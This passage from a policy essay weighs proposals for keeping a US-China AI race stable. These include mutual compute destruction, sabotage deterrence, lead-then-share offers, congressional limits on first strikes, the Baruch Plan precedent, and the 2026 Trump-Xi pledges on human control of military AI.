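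Both countries keep building data centres during these years, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal.

1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's army. China builds its own in Canada, within reach of America's.
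2. American chips stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message from China. Chinese chips need one from the United States.
3. If the United States breaks the deal, China stops sending the messages and sends troops to seize the data centres in Mongolia. The Americans there destroy the chips to keep them out of Chinese hands.
4. The United States does the same to China's data centres in Canada.

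Kokotajlo recommends using both the codes and the foreign sites, because engineers might find a way round the codes, and a physical safeguard such as a building in Mongolia is harder to cheat. The foreign sites should also make war less likely, because if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, near Washington, it could easily start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the sites, Kokotajlo thinks other countries would probably volunteer, since hosting would give them money and influence.

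Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), considers what would happen if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips. Compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033, or about 14 hours in 2040. By the same estimate, "Intelsat for AGI" has a weakness, because if the United States seized the half of the project's compute on its own soil and lost the rest, its progress would slow by a factor of only about 1.6.

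The safeguard therefore depends on the injured country acting quickly, and Davidson doubts that it would. If detection took several days, the cheat might already have superintelligence, or might have copied its model weights to a safe place before losing the data centres. Fear of retaliation, which deters governments from launching nuclear attacks, would here discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. China would know that destroying America's data centres meant losing its own.

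Destroying the data centres might not make China safer. Each country would keep the chips it owned before the deal, of which the United States would own 80% and China 8%. According to Davidson's figures, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China in 2040 if the data centres survived. If both sides destroyed them, it would have ten times as much, and China would be back in the position it had originally feared.

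A simple calculation shows how this could weaken the threat. Suppose China rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of losing its data centres at 30. If destroying America's data centres removed all danger of domination, China would do it whenever it thought the chance of domination was above 30%. If a 20% chance remained afterwards, China would act only above 50%. If its economy also came to depend more on AI, so that the harm of losing its data centres rose to 60, it would act only above 80%. An American government could then take much bigger risks with the deal before China would respond.

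Kokotajlo expects the cost to rise in this way, and thinks a high cost is useful because it would stop governments from destroying data centres over a trade dispute. Kokotajlo argues that if other countries believed the United States was about to conquer the world, they would destroy the data centres anyway. If they thought it would probably behave well, they might let it go ahead, and they might be wrong. Kokotajlo accepts that risk and thinks the world faces a worse one without the deal.

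Davidson points out that the two countries would have to destroy more than the data centres. Chip factories and robots could quickly replace those, so the countries would have to destroy them too, which would mean most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a mistaken detection could then wreck both economies. Davidson also suggests that countries stop building data centres and allow slow progress in software instead, so that a collapse would be less dangerous. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but notes that governments cannot uninvent algorithms the way they can destroy chips.

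### Who decides what counts as a breach

The two governments would also have to agree on when the threat applied. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the method is safe but American regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an online critique, argues that an agreement should replace such confrontations with rules for settling disputes, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Any rule that suited one country might be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want to give other nations the deciding vote.

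One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system. Until someone designs one, the author argued, open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than an unregulated race. That may be true for the world as a whole, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to disable a large part of its economy. The critic adds that a country less dependent on AI could gain by destroying everyone's data centres, even if nobody had broken the deal.

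Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that mutual vulnerability could itself cause a crisis. Nuclear submarines help to keep the peace because they can survive an attack and retaliate later, so their owner can wait before responding. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive an attack, so in a false alarm each side might rush to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own. Kokotajlo's case for foreign sites partly answers this, since a mistake there would kill fewer people than a missile strike on a home city, but the pressure to move first would remain.

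Friedman reports that the scenario's authors see a roughly 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, Larsen, one of those authors, thinks building more data centres makes sense only if both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. Friedman notes that many of the verification systems do not yet exist, so the plan does not currently meet Larsen's condition.

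### Sabotage instead of a promise

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals can already deter the leader from seeking sole dominance in AI. They expect that other states would sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeded, perhaps by secretly corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A leader that expected sabotage would not make the bid, so other nations would not have to rely on its promises.

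Sabotage does not entirely remove the need for promises. Deterrence works only if a country believes it will be punished for bad behaviour and not for good behaviour. If China might attack American AI projects no matter how cautious they were, the United States would gain nothing from caution. China would therefore have to promise to leave ordinary AI development alone, and the United States would have to believe it.

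Both governments would also need to recognise a bid for dominance. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the critic of *AI 2040* compares the warning signs of an AI breakthrough to a verdict from quarrelling experts. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI. Spies might learn much more if, as Kokotajlo assumes, Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. China would still have to decide which discovery justified an attack.

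Sabotage would also have to succeed repeatedly. The critic put the American lead over China at about eight months in July 2026. If each successful attack delayed the leading projects by two months, China would need four to catch up, and American companies would improve their security after each one. Destroying a data centre would achieve less if the company had copied its model weights elsewhere. These obstacles would push China to attack early, when it would know least about the threat.

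The attacks most likely to stop a determined leader are also the most likely to start a war. A corrupted training run might pass for an accident, but a missile strike on American soil would invite nuclear retaliation. A Chinese threat to launch one is therefore hard to believe unless China fears American AI more than nuclear war. Patell and Guest think a government could become that afraid if it believed its country's survival was at stake. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

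Preparing for sabotage can be provocative too. In September 2026, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* covered an exercise that CNAS had proposed on stopping Chinese AGI. A week later, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) presented the story to German readers as a call to bomb Chinese data centres. Either article would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to hide the country's most advanced AI work or speed it up, and either response would make sabotage harder.

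## Leading first and sharing afterwards

A rival that holds a switch or a veto could use it against a leader that had done nothing wrong, so many American strategists would give rivals neither. They want the United States, or a group of democracies, to reach AGI first and then offer everyone else good terms. The leader would be strong enough to break those terms, so other nations would have to rely on its institutions and reputation.

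History gives this view some support. *After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, argues that a state that emerges from a great war much stronger than the rest can gain by limiting its own power. Ruling by force is expensive, and weaker states cooperate more willingly with a leader that has tied itself to alliances and institutions. Democracies can make this commitment more credibly because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see changes of policy coming. After 1945 the United States spent about $13 billion on rebuilding Western Europe and ended its occupations of Japan and West Germany, which became its allies. But it was less restrained elsewhere, and the CIA helped to overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

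### Offers from a position of strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the plan in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and wanted the United States to build a clear lead, with close allies helping to develop the technology. Once it was obvious that the United States would win, it would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would give up its own superintelligence project and accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner thought an earlier agreement would be unstable, because a small lead could become decisive so quickly that each side would be tempted to abandon the agreement and race ahead.

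In the earlier game, a rival tolerated much less risk of aggression once it was sure that the advantage was coming. Aschenbrenner would make the offer after China had stopped doubting that the United States would gain the advantage, partly to head off a last desperate attack, but China would find the promise hardest to accept then. If the United States waited even longer, until China could no longer mount a useful attack, it would not need China to believe the promise, and only goodwill would make the United States keep it.

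Generous benefits would make a rival more willing to tolerate the risk of aggression. Suppose a restrained leader would later share products worth 20 to the rival, and an aggressive one would share nothing. With the game's earlier numbers, a rival that was certain of the advantage would then tolerate a 25% risk of aggression instead of 10%, because it would also lose the products if it attacked.

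Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries were better off joining than competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won. China's Communist Party treats the Soviet collapse as a warning, so it could easily read the strategy as a plan to remove it from power.

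Amodei has since paid more attention to how democracies might misuse AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but argued that democracies should not use AI in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The clearest limits he proposes, on mass surveillance and propaganda at home, protect a democracy's own citizens more than they protect foreign states.

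In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development when safety work cannot keep up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes action inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including with China. This goes some way beyond the 2024 plan, since it treats China as a partner in setting the pace as well as a competitor to outrun. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, but Wagman points out that they would not show Washington whether Beijing was complying, or show Beijing whether Washington was. Wagman proposes that both governments agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and pause specified work when those signs appear. For compliance to be worthwhile, cheating would have to be easy enough to detect and have serious enough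 consequences, but a state that already had a decisive advantage could ignore those consequences.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised humanity as a whole that it would use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter gives foreign governments no means of enforcing these pledges, and it cannot bind the American government. OpenAI has since abandoned its profit cap, which was a more specific commitment than the Charter's pledges.

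The US government has been more direct about wanting to stay ahead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and for exports to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes export packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and that are subject to export controls. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order meant to keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says he also told the military and intelligence agencies that month to adopt AI faster, while keeping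 it controllable and making clear who is accountable for it.

In September, just after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out working with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

| Offer | What other nations get | What they give in return | Their control over the leader |
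|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal | Peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise of non-interference | Their own superintelligence projects | None, except perhaps for close allies |
| Amodei's 2024 coalition | Growing access to the benefits of AI | Support for the coalition, or an end to competing with it | None for those outside it |
| OpenAI's Charter | A pledge that AGI will benefit everyone | Nothing | None |
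| American export programme | Chips, models and applications | Payment and compliance with export controls | Possession of some chips |

None of these offers specifies an income. The exports come closest to sharing control, because a country with American chips on its soil could seize them, though it would still depend on the United States for new chips and better models. Access without possession gives a country even less control. For example, on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

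### Making a first strike harder to order

If other nations must rely on American institutions, the United States could strengthen the institutions that limit its use of force. Patell and Guest, who are mainly concerned about a disarming first strike, suggest several reforms that need no new technology.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often order limited attacks without asking it. They must report such attacks within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Even these rules have gaps. In 2011, for example, the government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". An AI-enabled first strike might be over before the first deadline. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Its wording would determine whether it covered such a strike.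 A 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a swift attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

Covert action is another route to domination. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or tell nobody in advance and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline and ending the president's power to keep extending the secrecy. They also suggest informing the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might amount to a use of force.

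New AI weapons would probably begin in Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can "waive" normal reporting for a programme, so that only the two senior members and two staff of each relevant congressional committee are told about it. Patell and Guest would ban such waivers for weapons developed with AI. They also want the Pentagon to declare that it will use these weapons only in response to aggression, and to include its policy chief in talks with other countries. But a sudden interest in regulating secret AI weapons might convince a rival that the weapons were nearly ready.

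The president could also appoint people with a record of supporting other countries' sovereignty and the measured use of force. Rivals might not know about that record, and appointees can change their minds or lose their jobs. Patell and Guest consider appointments weak on their own but more useful alongside public commitments and new laws.

These reforms are a small sacrifice compared with handing over chips or votes, and they would make it harder for one president to start a war in secret. But they protect foreigners only if Congress would refuse to approve the war, and Congress might also want to dominate a rival. Laws also depend on people to carry them out. A president who wants to break the law today needs soldiers, officials and contractors, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did most of this work and obeyed the president, far fewer people could refuse.

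Reputation could also restrain the leader less, for a similar reason. Ikenberry argues that a leading state limits itself because coercion takes more resources than cooperation. AI that could run factories, armies and an occupation would greatly reduce the resources coercion takes.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch offered to give them up under international control. Baruch told the United Nations that before giving up a winning weapon, a country "must have more than words to reassure it". The Baruch Plan put the steps in this order:

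1. Governments would sign a treaty creating an international authority over atomic energy. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
3. It would own or manage all atomic plants that could help to make a weapon, and inspectors would look for secret ones.
4. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its technical knowledge.

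Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would then pass its own laws to punish violators, and the Security Council veto would remain.

Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The Soviet Union relied mainly on secrecy for protection. Inspectors would reveal its military sites and bomb project, and it could not take that knowledge back if the Americans later kept their bombs. The United States feared that if it destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union would build some in secret. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Changing the order of these steps might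 not have saved it, because in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may never have intended to stop.

The United States did not then use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. Some prominent people wanted it to use the threat, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. In 1950, soon after the monopoly ended, the policy paper NSC 68 rejected a surprise attack, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it might not work. This restraint during the monopoly is evidence for trusting a democracy with the lead, since the United States could have destroyed Soviet cities with little risk to its own.

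The American case is weaker evidence about a decisive advantage, which the United States never had. It had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. A military review in May 1949 concluded that the planned attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe. The United States therefore never had to decide whether to dominate a rival that could not resist. If AGI does not end nuclear deterrence either, as Fearon expects, the comparison is much closer and more encouraging.

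The Soviet Union could also expect to catch up, and with the help of spies it tested a bomb in August 1949. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to give up the prospect of catching up, which the Soviet Union refused to do.

Britain was a close ally, but its experience is less comforting. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised to share work on the bomb, never to use it against each other and to use it against others only by mutual consent. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most of the sharing. Most members of Congress did not know the agreement existed. In January 1948, when Britain needed American economic aid, it gave up its right of consent. Congress broke the promise to share, so a larger role for Congress might not always make American promises more reliable.

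### What other governments want

Chinese leaders say that no country should dominate others and that China does not want to. At the Communist Party's congress in 2022, Xi said that China would never seek hegemony, meaning dominance over other states, however developed it became. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and opposed using AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty. These statements would rule out the military superiority that Amodei proposed in 2024. But like an American promise, China's comes with no explanation of what would hold the country to it if it reached AGI first.

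China has also objected to rules that would let a few countries control access to AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. It would help countries coordinate their AI policies and help developing countries build up their own AI. They would then depend less on American companies, perhaps because they would depend more on Chinese ones. The proposal did not include a way for members to stop China from misusing a lead in AI.

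Developing countries want more than finished products. In UN negotiations, the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, has asked for money, training, technology and an equal part in making the rules. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member state. Better training and more computers would help developing countries benefit from AGI, and a seat in the dialogue would let them object to how the leader used it, but none of these would let them stop the leader from using it that way.

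American officials have rejected any stronger role for the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposed attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged leaders to adopt safeguards for AI, and Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

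### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The two leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

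Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect it, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

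The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries "should" coordinate on the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but doesn't say whether the plan will cover AI. By contrast, both governments' accounts of Xi's November 2024 meeting with President Biden included an agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

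*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Even if both governments followed it perfectly, it would only prevent AI from starting a major attack without a human, and a president could still order one. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported a promise not to exploit an AI lead, a limit on how large that lead could become, or any inspections.

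Patell and Guest would call most of this "cheap talk", because a leading power can make such statements without giving anything up, whatever it intends. They still think regular meetings are useful. Each side learns something about what the other wants, can check whether the other's intentions have changed, and has somewhere to negotiate stronger commitments. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

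In Shenzhen, Trump offered Xi a more personal assurance that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the United States could reach AGI under a president who has made Xi no such promise.
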